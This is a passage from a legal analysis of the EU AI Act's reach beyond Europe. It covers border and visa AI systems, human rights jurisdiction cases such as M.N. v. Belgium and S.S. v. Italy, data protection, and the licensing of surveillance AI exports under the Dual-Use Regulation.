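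Vavoula worries most about a central repository that will produce statistics from all the databases, probably with AI. Its data will be anonymous, so data protection law will not apply, and the Act's delay could leave the repository unsupervised until 2030. If it only produces statistics and forecasts about groups, point 7 does not cover it, and the Act will require little of it even after the transition ends.

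The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI at EU agencies such as eu-LISA and Frontex. It can fine them up to €1.5 million for using a banned system and up to €750,000 for other breaches. In January 2025, under other rules, it reprimanded Frontex for passing personal data about suspects to Europol, the EU's police agency, without checking that each transfer was strictly necessary.

### Who wanted the flexibility

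Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* summarises an analysis of more than 100 documents by the journalists' network Investigate Europe. The analysis found that France led the push for AI Act exceptions for police and border agencies, with support from Italy, Hungary, Sweden and several others. France and other countries also wanted immigration and border authorities to be able to use emotion recognition. Greece asked for live biometric analysis in public places that would cover refugees and asylum seekers as well as citizens.

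Irina Orssich of the AI Office says that member states may adopt stricter rules but not looser ones, though their supervisors may differ somewhat in practice. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expects the exceptions to have little effect, while Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, points out that oversight mostly begins after a violation. This matters especially in migration, because the person may already be in another country by the time a supervisor intervenes.

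### Whether Article 2(4) covers border cooperation

Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act exempts a foreign authority or international organisation if it uses an AI system under "international cooperation or agreements for law enforcement and judicial cooperation" with the EU or a member state and provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Under Recital 22, the bodies that supervise European police and judicial authorities should assess these safeguards.

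A foreign police force that runs a suspect's photograph through its face recognition system for Italian prosecutors can clearly qualify for the exemption in Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act. Border cooperation is harder to place because the exemption does not mention it. When legislators wanted a rule to cover both police and migration authorities, they named both, as in Articles 14(5) and 49(4). The Act also defines law enforcement by reference to criminal offences and threats to public security, which does not cover an agreement to take back people whose visas have expired.

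A government could answer that a coast guard searching for boats is detecting offences, because smuggling people is a crime and some countries also punish those who leave without papers. It might also make the weak argument that "international cooperation" is a category of its own, so that any form of cooperation would be enough. That reading would make the limit to law enforcement almost pointless, and the Court of Justice interprets exceptions strictly.

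Many border agreements cover both smuggling and migration control, so the most workable approach is to assess each use separately. A coast guard could be exempt when it helps Italian police trace a smuggling network, but probably not when it sends Frontex the positions of all migrant boats, unless it is investigating an offence. In either case the safeguards must be adequate, which may be hard to establish where people the coast guard intercepts face ill-treatment.

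Companies cannot use the exemption because it covers only public authorities and international organisations, so a private supplier is still subject to the Act whenever Article 2(1) applies to it. Frontex cannot use the exemption either, because it is an EU agency.

### A visa applicant in Nairobi

Governments already score visa applicants. In 2023 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been profiling applicants since 2015, using data such as nationality, gender and age. Applicants with high scores faced more intensive checks.

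Suppose a nurse in Nairobi applies in 2031, after the transition periods have ended, for a visa to visit a sister in Utrecht, and a Dutch ministry uses an AI system to estimate the risk that the nurse will overstay. Although the nurse and the consulate are in Kenya, the Act applies to the ministry as a deployer under Article 2(1)(b), because the ministry is established in the Netherlands and uses the system under its own authority. The system is high-risk, and because it profiles people, its provider cannot use the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk.

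Before using the system, the ministry must assess how it could affect fundamental rights and which groups it is likely to affect, such as young applicants from particular countries. The ministry must also assign trained staff who can overrule a score, and it must tell the nurse that it is using AI. The two-person rule does not apply, because a score is not a biometric match. A Kenyan journalist cannot find the system in the EU database. The Visa Code, which governs short-stay visas, separately requires the consulate to give reasons for a refusal. Whether the nurse can rely on any of this in court depends partly on human rights law.

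Consulates often use private companies to collect applications. If a Kenyan contractor also ran the scoring system for the ministry, the ministry would probably remain the deployer because it would control how the system was used. The contractor's position is less clear, because the output rule requires the score to be used in the EU and the officer who reads it sits in Nairobi. The GDPR expressly covers consulates, but the AI Act has no equivalent clause. If officials in The Hague decide the application, as they may in a difficult case, the score is clearly used in the EU.

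### A traveller off the Tunisian coast

The EU pays for border control well beyond its borders. In 2023 it promised Tunisia €105 million for border management and related work. Suppose an EU fund pays for cameras along the Tunisian coast, with software that detects people and boats. The Tunisian coast guard uses the system to detect a man from Guinea in a boat near Sfax, stops the boat and takes everyone back to land.

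The AI Act does not apply, because nobody used the system or its output in the EU. Paying for a system is not one of the grounds for applying the Act in Article 2(1), and it does not by itself make the Commission a provider or a deployer. The coast guard does not need the exemption in Article 2(4), because the Act does not cover it in the first place.

The result can change when the coast guard shares what the system finds:

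| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The coast guard stops the boat itself | No |
| It sends an alert to Rome, and officials there direct a rescue or interception | Yes under the output rule, unless Article 2(4) exempts the coast guard; the supplier is covered either way |
| An Italian ship uses the alert directly on the high seas | Doubtful, because the ship is not clearly "in the Union" |
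| Frontex staff operate the system | Yes, because Frontex is a deployer established in the EU |

The output rule therefore depends on information reaching Europe, although the man may suffer the same harm if it stays in Tunisia. He has less protection under the Act if the coast guard acts alone than if it informs the Italian authorities. EDRi criticises a related gap concerning sales of European surveillance technology to foreign governments, though these sales mainly raise questions of export law.

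Funding rules can also influence how the coast guard uses the system. The Commission can demand a human rights assessment before it pays and stop later payments if the coast guard abuses the equipment. In 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found that the Commission's safeguards had not ensured such assessments for surveillance projects in Africa. A grant agreement can also require logs and inspections, but the recipient owes these obligations to the EU, not to the man in the boat.

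## What rights people abroad have against the state using the system

The AI Act gives the nurse in Nairobi and the man in the boat off Sfax few rights they could enforce in court. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers, it does not apply if the Tunisian coast guard acts alone, and its national security exemption can exclude a system from its scope. Both would have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, data protection law or a national constitution. Each has its own test for whether a state owes anything to someone outside its territory.

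### Jurisdiction under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom and Turkey, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against them. Article 1 requires each state to secure the Convention's rights to everyone within its "jurisdiction", which here means a relationship that makes the state responsible for a person's rights, rather than a power to make or enforce rules. If that relationship is missing, the court rejects the complaint without deciding whether the state violated the person's rights.

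An early draft of the European Convention on Human Rights protected people "residing" in the states' territories. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), the drafters chose the wider word "jurisdiction" to include people who were present without living there. That history offers little support to someone in Nairobi, because the Court treats jurisdiction as mainly territorial, with exceptions when a state controls an area abroad or has a person abroad in its power.

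*Banković* (2001) set the outer limit of a state's jurisdiction abroad. NATO aircraft had bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade in 1999, and relatives of the dead argued that a state has jurisdiction over anyone its acts harm, wherever they are. The Court rejected this argument. The NATO states could bomb people in Belgrade, but they did not hold them in custody or govern the city.

The Court has since abandoned part of its reasoning in *Banković*, which treated a state as owing either all Convention rights or none. It now accepts that a state holding a prisoner abroad owes the rights relevant to that situation. In July 2025 it also held that Russia had jurisdiction over the victims of its attacks in parts of Ukraine that it did not control, because Russia had planned the attacks as a way of taking control. But the Court has kept the central point of *Banković*, that a harmful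 effect on someone abroad is not enough to establish jurisdiction.

In *Al-Skeini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had jurisdiction over six Iraqis who died in Basra in 2003, most of them shot by British soldiers. Britain had jurisdiction because it was then an occupying power that had taken over some of the work of a government, including security, and the deaths occurred during its security operations. The Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026) summarises *Abdulaal Naser*, an October 2025 decision in which the Court held that 21 Iraqi applicants were outside Denmark's jurisdiction. Danish soldiers had joined a search and arrest operation near Basra at the request of the Iraqi authorities in November 2004, five months after the occupation ended.

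In *Hirsi Jamaa* (2012), physical control was decisive. Italy stopped Somali and Eritrean migrants at sea and took them back to Libya on its military ships. It argued that this was a rescue involving little control over the migrants. The Court found that they were under continuous and exclusive Italian control from boarding until the crews handed them over.

The case closest to the nurse's is *M.N. and Others v. Belgium*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2020. In August 2016 a Syrian couple applied at the Belgian embassy in Beirut for visas for themselves and their two children, so that they could claim asylum in Belgium. Belgium refused, and kept refusing after a Belgian tribunal ordered it to issue the visas. The court accepted that Belgium had exercised a public power by deciding who could enter, but held that this did not bring the family under Belgium's jurisdiction.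 The family were not Belgian, had chosen the embassy freely and could leave it when they wished. It made no difference whether officials in Brussels or diplomats in Beirut took the decision.

In *M.N. u.a. gg. Belgien* (2020), extracted in a German database of asylum law, the judges also warned that the Convention would apply almost everywhere if anyone could bring themselves within a state's jurisdiction by filling in a form. States would then have to admit people at risk of ill-treatment anywhere in the world.

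In *Wieder and Guarnieri* (2023), two researchers living in the United States and Germany complained to the European Court of Human Rights that British intelligence agencies might have intercepted and searched their communications. Britain argued that any harm to their privacy occurred where they lived. The Court disagreed because the main interference was the searching, examination and use of the messages, all of which the agencies did in Britain. It compared this to a state seizing a house, which interferes with the owner's rights where the house is, even if the owner is abroad. The Court then found that Britain had violated the researchers' right to privacy.

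The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in 2024 to EncroChat, an encrypted phone service. French investigators had hacked handsets in many countries from a server in France and passed data about British users to the British police. The Court found that France had jurisdiction even though the phones were in Britain, but it rejected the complaints because the applicants had not first used the French courts.

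In both *M.N.* and *Wieder*, officials at home acted in ways that affected people abroad. The Court can distinguish the cases because searching a message is itself the breach of privacy, whereas the ill-treatment the Syrian family feared would have happened in Syria. The result is still uncomfortable, because a person abroad has a stronger claim over a searched email than over a visa refusal that leaves a family in a war zone. Governments that want to limit *Wieder* can point out that the Court has repeatedly required control over a person, rather than over the person's interests, most recently in 2025 in the case of the South African runner Caster Semenya. But that requirement applies to acts abroad, and in *Wieder* the Court treated the search as an act at home.

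### The EU Charter and humanitarian visas

Unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not limit its protection to people within a state's jurisdiction. Under Article 51, the Charter applies to EU bodies in everything they do and to member states when they implement EU law, with no mention of territory. The Court of Justice held in *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013) that the Charter applies whenever EU law applies. Someone abroad therefore needs to show that EU law governs what the state did, which is often easier than showing that the state controlled them.

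This test has helped some visa applicants, but not those in the most important case, *X and X* (2017). Another Syrian family had applied at the Belgian embassy in Beirut for humanitarian visas. The Court's Advocate General thought that the Charter obliged Belgium to issue them. The judges held that the EU's Visa Code covers only stays of up to 90 days, and this family intended to claim asylum and remain. Only national law governed their visas, so the Charter did not apply. The Strasbourg judges later cited this ruling in *M.N.* to support their view that states remain free to control entry.

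An applicant for an ordinary short visit is in a much better position. In *El Hassani* (2017), the Polish consul in Rabat had refused a Moroccan a visa, and the Court of Justice held that member states must allow an appeal to a court. In 2020 the Court held that the Netherlands, which had refused visas because another member state objected, had to name that state and give the specific ground for refusal. The applicants lived in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and their rights did not depend on showing that the Netherlands controlled them.

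The Charter gives the rights to privacy, data protection and an effective remedy to "everyone", so nationality is not the main obstacle to refugees relying on the AI Act in court. Ibsais nevertheless doubts that they can do so as EU citizens can. Ibsais's argument from *Johnston*, a 1986 case about arming policewomen in Northern Ireland, is stronger. The Court of Justice held that states must limit public safety exceptions to what is appropriate and necessary, and that courts must be able to review them. If EU law applies, a government that invokes security to justify a border system would have to meet the same requirements.

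The Charter has already limited the use of AI on foreign travellers. EU law requires airlines to give governments data about passengers on flights into and out of the EU. According to Prabu and Wisniak, France has used risk assessments from the company Idemia since 2016 to flag passengers by their routes or payment methods. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice held that authorities may not use self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that officials might be unable to explain why such a program had flagged someone, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy. The ruling protects foreign passengers as much as EU citizens.

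### Data protection law

The GDPR's establishment rule depends on the controller's activities, so it protects people abroad when the controller is established in the EU. According to Recital 14, this protection applies whatever a person's nationality or place of residence. An Italian living in Chicago therefore has GDPR rights against a ministry in Rome, and the nurse in Nairobi has them against a ministry in The Hague.

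The nurse can ask the ministry for a copy of the data, have errors corrected, complain to the Dutch data protection authority and sue in the Dutch courts. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a score can be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Article 22 may therefore apply even if a consular officer signs whatever the software suggests, though a national or EU law with suitable safeguards can authorise such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision.

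The GDPR does not cover national security, subject to the limits from *La Quadrature du Net* on orders to telecoms companies. It also does not cover policing, which has its own directive. Like the GDPR, the directive protects people regardless of nationality or residence, but it lets police withhold more. If telling suspects what data police hold on them would harm an investigation, police can refuse, and the suspects may have to ask the supervisory authority to check the data instead. Border guards can work under both the GDPR and the directive on the same day, since refusing entry is a migration matter and investigating smugglers is policing.

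### German and American constitutional law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further than the European Court of Human Rights. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, searched the communications of foreigners abroad in bulk, under a law that did not treat them as having constitutional rights. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders challenged the law. In May 2020 the court held that the German constitution binds German authorities wherever they act, so its rights to telecommunications privacy and press freedom protect foreigners abroad from German surveillance.

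The judges allowed bulk surveillance but required limits on the volume of data, special protection for journalists and lawyers, rules on sharing with foreign services, and independent oversight with court-like powers. Parliament created an oversight council, which began work in 2022. The ruling covers the state's own interference with rights, and the judges left open how far other constitutional duties extend abroad.

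In July 2025, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a case brought by Yemenis who had lost relatives in an American drone strike. American drone operations relied on the Ramstein air base in Germany. The court accepted that Germany may have to protect foreigners abroad from another state if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The Yemenis lost because the judges did not find such a danger. The ruling may still matter to people whom a foreign army targets with AI running in Germany.

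American law generally gives foreigners abroad few rights against the US government. In *Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, allowing agencies to collect the messages of non-Americans abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. When a US consulate refuses a foreigner a visa, the applicant can almost never challenge the refusal in an American court.

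Europeans have negotiated a partial remedy. A 2022 executive order requires American surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and created a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from approved countries. In *Latombe* (September 2025), the EU's General Court upheld the data-transfer arrangement that depends on the order, and Latombe appealed. A president can withdraw an executive order, and the remedy doesn't help people in countries the US government has not approved.

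### A visa score

The Dutch courts would hear the nurse's appeal against a refusal, because EU law governs the short-stay visa the nurse wants. They would also hear a GDPR complaint about the score. In Strasbourg, a complaint about the refusal itself would probably fail under *M.N.* The Court has heard visa cases from people abroad who already had a family life in the state concerned, but adult siblings usually qualify only if they depend on each other to an unusual degree. A husband in Nairobi whose wife lives in Utrecht would have a better chance.

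Whether the Strasbourg court would hear a complaint about the scoring alone is unsettled. On the reasoning in *Wieder*, the ministry interferes with the nurse's privacy in The Hague, where its software analyses the data. The Dutch government could answer that the nurse supplied the data voluntarily and is trying to get round *M.N.* The nurse's argument seems better, because a ruling on how the ministry handles data would not oblige it to let anyone in, and that obligation was what worried the judges in *M.N.*

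It is also unsettled whether the Charter applies when a state uses AI to examine long-stay visa applications. Under *X and X*, the Charter does not govern the refusal of a humanitarian visa. But the AI Act's high-risk list covers AI that helps examine visa applications, without distinguishing short stays from long ones, and the GDPR covers the data. An applicant could argue that the Charter now applies to the use of the AI system, though not to the right to a visa. A court that agreed could order the ministry to reconsider the application without the system's score.

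People abroad may also depend on an organisation in the state using the system to bring a case. The British Home Office used software that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged it in the English courts, and the Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020 before any ruling.

### Foreign communications analysed at home

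If a British agency runs a language model in Cheltenham over emails between Lahore and Toronto, the Strasbourg court would very probably accept jurisdiction after *Wieder*. Germany's Constitutional Court would apply the same principle to the BND. The EU Charter would apply only if, as in *La Quadrature du Net*, the state had ordered a telecoms company to store or hand over the messages.

People abroad whose claims are heard may still lose, because the Strasbourg Court allows bulk interception with adequate safeguards. In *Big Brother Watch* it described a process that intrudes more at each stage, from collecting messages, through filtering them with search terms, to an analyst reading them. An AI model can read and summarise every message before any analyst looks at one, so the most revealing step may come at the stage the Court considered least intrusive. The Court already counts automated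 searching as an interference, and a summary of someone's political contacts is revealing whether a person or a model wrote it. Both points count against the argument a government would make, that nobody's privacy suffers much until a human sees the result.

The location of the computers could also matter. In the EncroChat case the Court noted that nobody had claimed France stored the data abroad. If a European agency rented servers in Virginia but its analysts worked in its own country, the interference would arguably still take place where they gave the instructions and used the results. If the analysts were abroad as well, the territorial argument would be much weaker, and a person in Lahore would have to show that they were under the agency's control.

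### Boats seen from the air

Aerial surveillance is the hardest of the three uses to challenge in Strasbourg. In November 2017 Rome's rescue centre received a distress call from a dinghy that had left Libya with about 150 people on board. According to EU Law Analysis' *A sound legal argument but wrong medium* (2025), the centre shared the position with nearby ships, and a Libyan patrol boat took command. An aid organisation's ship brought 59 people to Italy, the Libyans took 47 back to Libya, and at least 20 people died.

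In *S.S. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that the survivors had not been within Italy's jurisdiction. No Italian ship or agent had controlled them, and nothing suggested that officials in Rome could influence the Libyan crew. Italy had paid for and equipped the Libyan coast guard, but the Court did not accept that this gave it control over the sea off Libya. The Court feared that states would hesitate to answer distress calls if doing so made them responsible for everyone in the boat. The Court's *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025) adds that other international law, including the rules on rescue at sea and refugees, still applied, but the Court has no power to enforce those rules.

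EU Law Analysis says the applicants failed more because of the facts than the theory, describing the facts as too thin to support their ambitious idea of control. A system that follows boats continuously might produce a stronger case. If Italian officers used live drone pictures to direct a Libyan patrol boat toward a particular dinghy, applicants could show an influence that was missing in 2017. But they would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and the two governments would hold the records.

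| After software detects a boat | Would Strasbourg accept jurisdiction? |
|---|---|
| An Italian navy ship takes the people aboard | Yes, as in *Hirsi Jamaa* |
| The boat has already entered Italian waters | Yes, because the people are on Italian territory |
| Officials order the captain of an Italian ferry to take them back | Very probably |
| Rome sends the position to Libya, and a Libyan ship takes them back | No, as in *S.S.* |
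| Italian officers direct the Libyan ship from a live video feed | Unsettled |

In *Mansouri* (2025), a Tunisian man whom Italian police had refused entry said that the crew of an Italian cruise ship locked him in a cabin for the seven-day voyage back. The European Court of Human Rights held that he was within Italy's jurisdiction and that Italy was responsible for the captain's actions, because the captain was carrying out a public order.

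Nobody can sue Frontex in the European Court of Human Rights, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. But the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds Frontex as an EU agency wherever it operates, and people can claim damages from it in the EU courts. They must prove that Frontex acted unlawfully and caused the harm, which is difficult if it only reported a boat's position and a Libyan crew intercepted the boat.

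Two judgments of December 2025 made such claims somewhat easier. In *WS and Others*, a Syrian family sued over a 2016 flight that returned them from Greece to Turkey. The Court of Justice held that Frontex had to check that each person on the flight was subject to a return decision, and overturned a ruling that had cleared the agency. In *Hamoudi*, a Syrian man said that Greek officers had forced him and others back out to sea in 2020 while a Frontex surveillance plane passed overhead. The General Court had dismissed his claim for lack of proof. The Court of Justice sent the case back, holding that people in this position need only offer initial evidence that the expulsion took place, after which the judges must investigate. Neither judgment decides whether Frontex is liable for passing a boat's position to Libya.

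Data protection law adds little here. A picture of a dinghy from several thousand metres up may identify nobody, in which case it is not personal data. If the software recognises faces or tracks a passenger's phone, it is processing personal data, and the people in the boat could ask Frontex what it had recorded about them.

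## Surveillance and other AI systems exported from the EU

A European company could sell cameras and detection software to the Tunisian coast guard without coming under the AI Act, because a sale to a foreign government has none of the links to the EU listed in Article 2(1). In principle, a company in the EU may therefore export a system that the Act prohibits within the EU.

The Act's bans have the same limit. According to *Chapter II*, an unofficial guide to Article 5, a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, but the bans cover only what happens in the EU. The Act defines "placing on the market" as placing on the EU market. Its definition of "putting into service" is slightly ambiguous, because it covers supply "to the deployer or for own use in the Union", where "in the Union" could apply only to "own use". Article 2(1)(a) makes that reading hard to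 defend, since it covers providers who put systems into service in the EU.

The ban on live face recognition is narrower still, because it prohibits only police use, not sales. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, criticised this limit in the Commission's first draft, and the final wording keeps it. Legislators could hardly have banned all sales, because they let European police use such systems in some cases, such as to find trafficking victims.

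### How Parliament's export rule disappeared

The European Parliament adopted a position on 14 June 2023 that would have extended the AI Act to providers who marketed banned systems, or put them into service, outside the EU, if the provider or the distributor was located in the EU (Amendment 147). Under a proposed addition to the recitals, practices the EU considers unacceptable should "equally be deemed to be unacceptable outside the Union".

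The amendment had a drafting flaw. Parliament kept a definition of "putting into service" that referred to the Union market, so on a literal reading nobody could put a system into service outside it. A court could have relied on the recital for Parliament's intent, but a company facing a large fine would have argued for the literal reading.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position contained an export rule like Parliament's. Negotiators discussed the Act's scope in October 2023 without agreeing. On 24 November the Council's presidency circulated a comparison of the texts, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), which marked Parliament's export rule "deleted" without giving a reason. The entry was still marked as open, but exports were not among the twelve political topics that the presidency listed for the final round in December. According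 to Agence Europe, the Council seemed to have the upper hand on the day when negotiators dealt with banned practices and national security. The final Act has no export rule.

The AI Omnibus did not add an export ban in 2026. As a result, the new ban on systems that digitally undress people without their consent doesn't stop a company in Sofia from selling such an app only to customers outside the EU, although criminal law might.

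### Selling a system, running it and using it abroad

Suppose the interior ministry of a country outside Europe orders facial recognition software for video from a contractor in Lille. If the contractor delivers the software and the ministry runs it in its own country, the AI Act does not apply, and the main legal obstacle is getting an export licence.

The contractor could instead keep the software in Lille, have its own staff search the ministry's video and send back the names. It would then probably be a deployer established in the EU, because its staff operate the system, even if the ministry chooses whom to look for. It would also have put the system into service for its own use in the EU. The wording of the ban on live face recognition does not limit it to streets in Europe, so the contractor could breach it by searching live video from a foreign capital. The contractor might argue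 that the harm occurs elsewhere, and that Article 1 describes the Act's purpose as protection against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union", but that phrase can just as easily describe the systems. It would have a better defence if the ministry used the results exclusively for national security, since the exemption in Article 2(3) probably extends to foreign states.

The GDPR's establishment rule also covers the contractor's work on the data, wherever the people in the video live. An export licence is probably unnecessary, because the software stays in the EU and only search results leave.

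The AI Act applies most clearly when an EU body uses a system on people abroad. If a member state's embassy in Cairo used emotion recognition to monitor its local clerks, the state would be a deployer established in the EU, and the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has no exception for workplaces abroad.

| What happens | AI Act | Export licence |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry buys the software and runs it at home | Does not apply | Needed if the software is on the control list or the catch-all covers it |
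| The ministry logs in to software on servers in Lille | Probably does not apply | Unclear whether remote access counts as an export |
| The contractor's staff run the searches in Lille | Probably applies | Probably not needed |
| An EU government uses the system on people abroad | Applies, unless the use is exempt | Does not limit how the government uses it |

The contractor therefore has fewer duties toward the people in the video if it hands the software over completely, but it then loses any control over how the ministry uses it.

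### From the control list to the licence

The licensing rules come from Regulation 2021/821, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, which controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EU adopted it after nearly a decade of lawmaking, partly to keep surveillance tools away from abusive governments. Human Rights Watch (2021) called the improvements so fragile that their effect would depend entirely on how rigorously governments carried them out.

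The contractor would start with Annex I, the list of items that need an authorisation before they leave the EU. The Commission updates the list, mostly to match decisions of international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, five categories of cyber-surveillance tools have been added to the list since 2013. All are designed specifically for police and intelligence agencies, such as systems for intercepting phone calls. Face recognition, which also has many civilian uses, is not among them.

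For items that are not on the list, the contractor would have to check Article 5, the Regulation's catch-all provision. It applies to cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or of the laws of war. The national licensing authority can tell the exporter that it needs a licence. If the exporter learns of the intended misuse through its own checks, it has to inform the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

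The Commission's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024) describe these checks for exporters. Under the guidelines, a company should examine how someone could misuse the product, assess the parties to the deal and plan for possible harm. Advertising that stresses a product's covert abilities is one warning sign. The guidelines are not binding, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, and exporters remain responsible for complying with the Regulation.

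A weakness of the procedure is that the exporter's duty to report depends on what it knows. The Commission interprets "aware" as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so suspicion is not enough unless national law provides otherwise. A company that asks few questions will rarely learn of the misuse, and one that asks more may lose the sale to a competitor that asked nothing.

The authority of the member state where the exporter is established then decides whether to grant the licence, and it must consider the risk of repression. If another member state has recently refused an essentially identical deal, the authority must consult that state first, but it can still approve the sale. The Commission cannot overrule it. Member states can also control unlisted items on their own initiative for reasons of public security or human rights, and Germany and Spain have done so for systems that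 store intercepted data.

In the last step, the Commission collects licensing data from the member states, using a method it agreed with them in January 2024, and publishes the data in an annual report. The report on 2024 came out in June 2026.

### Face recognition in the 2024 guidelines

Whether the catch-all covers the contractor's software depends on the Regulation's definition of a cyber-surveillance item. The item must be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the guidelines, an item is specially designed if it was developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is covert if the person under surveillance cannot objectively expect it.

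The Commission's guidelines state that face and emotion recognition used to monitor or analyse stored video "could fall within the scope" of the definition. SIPRI finds this ambiguous because police often take the video from visible cameras. People who see a camera can expect to be filmed, so an exporter could argue that the system is not covert.

A reasonable answer to that argument is that a pedestrian may expect to be filmed without expecting software to pick out their face, attach a name to it and trace their movements over the past month. If the test is what people can expect the system to do with the pictures, software like the contractor's could meet it even when the cameras are visible. The authorities have not settled the question publicly, and the guidelines contain no worked examples, although businesses asked for them.

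The definition fits some other AI systems better. A program built to summarise intercepted messages for a security service should qualify, because it analyses telecommunications data without the senders' knowledge. A general-purpose language model that could do the same job would not, because nobody designed it mainly for spying.

Many systems that the AI Act bans fall outside the definition. For example, a company could sell emotion recognition to call centres abroad that tell their staff about it. The monitoring would not be covert and would hardly amount to internal repression, so the company would not need a licence, even though the same use is illegal in the EU.

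### What European companies have sold

In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They granted 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 granted and 20 refused in 2023, so the share of decided cases they refused fell from nearly 6% to about 4%. This share is weak evidence of how strict they are, since exporters may drop doubtful deals before applying, and some of the equipment goes to countries with decent safeguards. The figures are also a poor guide to AI exports, because 233 of the 320 applications were for telecoms interception systems. SIPRI wrote in October 2024 that use of the catch-all had been limited, probably because exporters did not know how to apply it.

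Most of what the public knows about individual sales comes from human rights groups. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that Chinese authorities had bought surveillance technology from companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands. The French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had sold face recognition to the Shanghai police in 2015. The Dutch company Noldus had sold FaceReader, which analyses facial expressions, to China's Ministry of Public Security. Amnesty said in *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, a statement from the negotiations on the AI Act, that China had used European systems in programmes targeting Uyghurs, and that Israeli police used a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem.

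The Chinese sales predate the catch-all, which has applied since September 2021. If Idemia received the same order today, it would have to consider whether the Shanghai police planned to use the software for repression, and its licensing authority could stop the sale. Both depend on the definition of covert surveillance, which is unsettled.

Parliament's export rule would have covered fewer of these sales than its supporters may have assumed, because it applied only to systems banned by the AI Act. Parliament's list of bans was long and included emotion recognition in policing and much face recognition on recorded video, but the Council cut it back in the same negotiations. The final Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, so selling FaceReader to a police ministry would still be lawful even if the export rule had survived. The rule would not have covered ordinary cameras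 either, because they are not AI systems.

More recent evidence concerns products that already need a licence. For *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states, and about half replied. The Record reported that the documents showed companies in Bulgaria, Poland, Finland, Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic had sold surveillance technology to more than two dozen countries with a history of human rights violations. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain refused to provide records or did not answer. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's examples include interception systems and intrusion software, which breaks into phones and computers, for Azerbaijan and Rwanda.

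In June 2026 Human Rights Watch reported that between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria had licensed exports of surveillance equipment to countries likely to use it for repression. The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* quotes Human Rights Watch researcher Zach Campbell, who said that the buyers included police, military and intelligence agencies. Some of these licences predate the 2021 Regulation, and a licence doesn't prove that the buyer used the equipment against journalists or activists. Still, the records suggest that a longer control list would achieve little if national authorities approve nearly everything on it.

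### The dispute over an export ban

Supporters of an export ban argue mainly from consistency. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International called it a "flagrant double-standard" to debate banning technologies as intolerable in Europe while letting companies sell them to everyone else. They argue that a practice that violates human dignity does so wherever it is used. People affected abroad usually have no claim against the European seller under the AI Act, and human rights courts would rarely treat them as within the exporting state's jurisdiction. A ban on sales would be one of the few European measures that could protect them. It would also remove exporters' incentive to avoid asking how customers intend to use the technology, because those intentions would matter less.

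Industry's objections were partly legal. *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, argued that the Act's legal basis did not allow export bans, that a ban could conflict with the EU's trade commitments, and that nobody had assessed its impact. The association wanted any controls to go into general export law after international coordination. The point about legal basis is fair, because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. But the EU also has a power over foreign trade, which it used for a very similar purpose in Regulation 2019/125. That regulation bans exports of goods such as gallows and electric chairs, which have no practical use except execution or torture.

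CCIA Europe also doubted that a ban by the EU alone would work. If the aim is to reduce surveillance, this is probably right for face recognition, since police forces can buy comparable systems from Chinese and other suppliers. The argument is weaker for specialised tools with few makers. It also does not address the view that European companies should stay out of the business even if others take it over.

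Governments have their own reason to resist an EU-wide ban. Licences for interception equipment are part of their foreign and security policy, and a ministry may want an allied intelligence service to have good tools. A ban would take the licensing decision away from them, which helps to explain why the Council showed no interest in Parliament's amendment.

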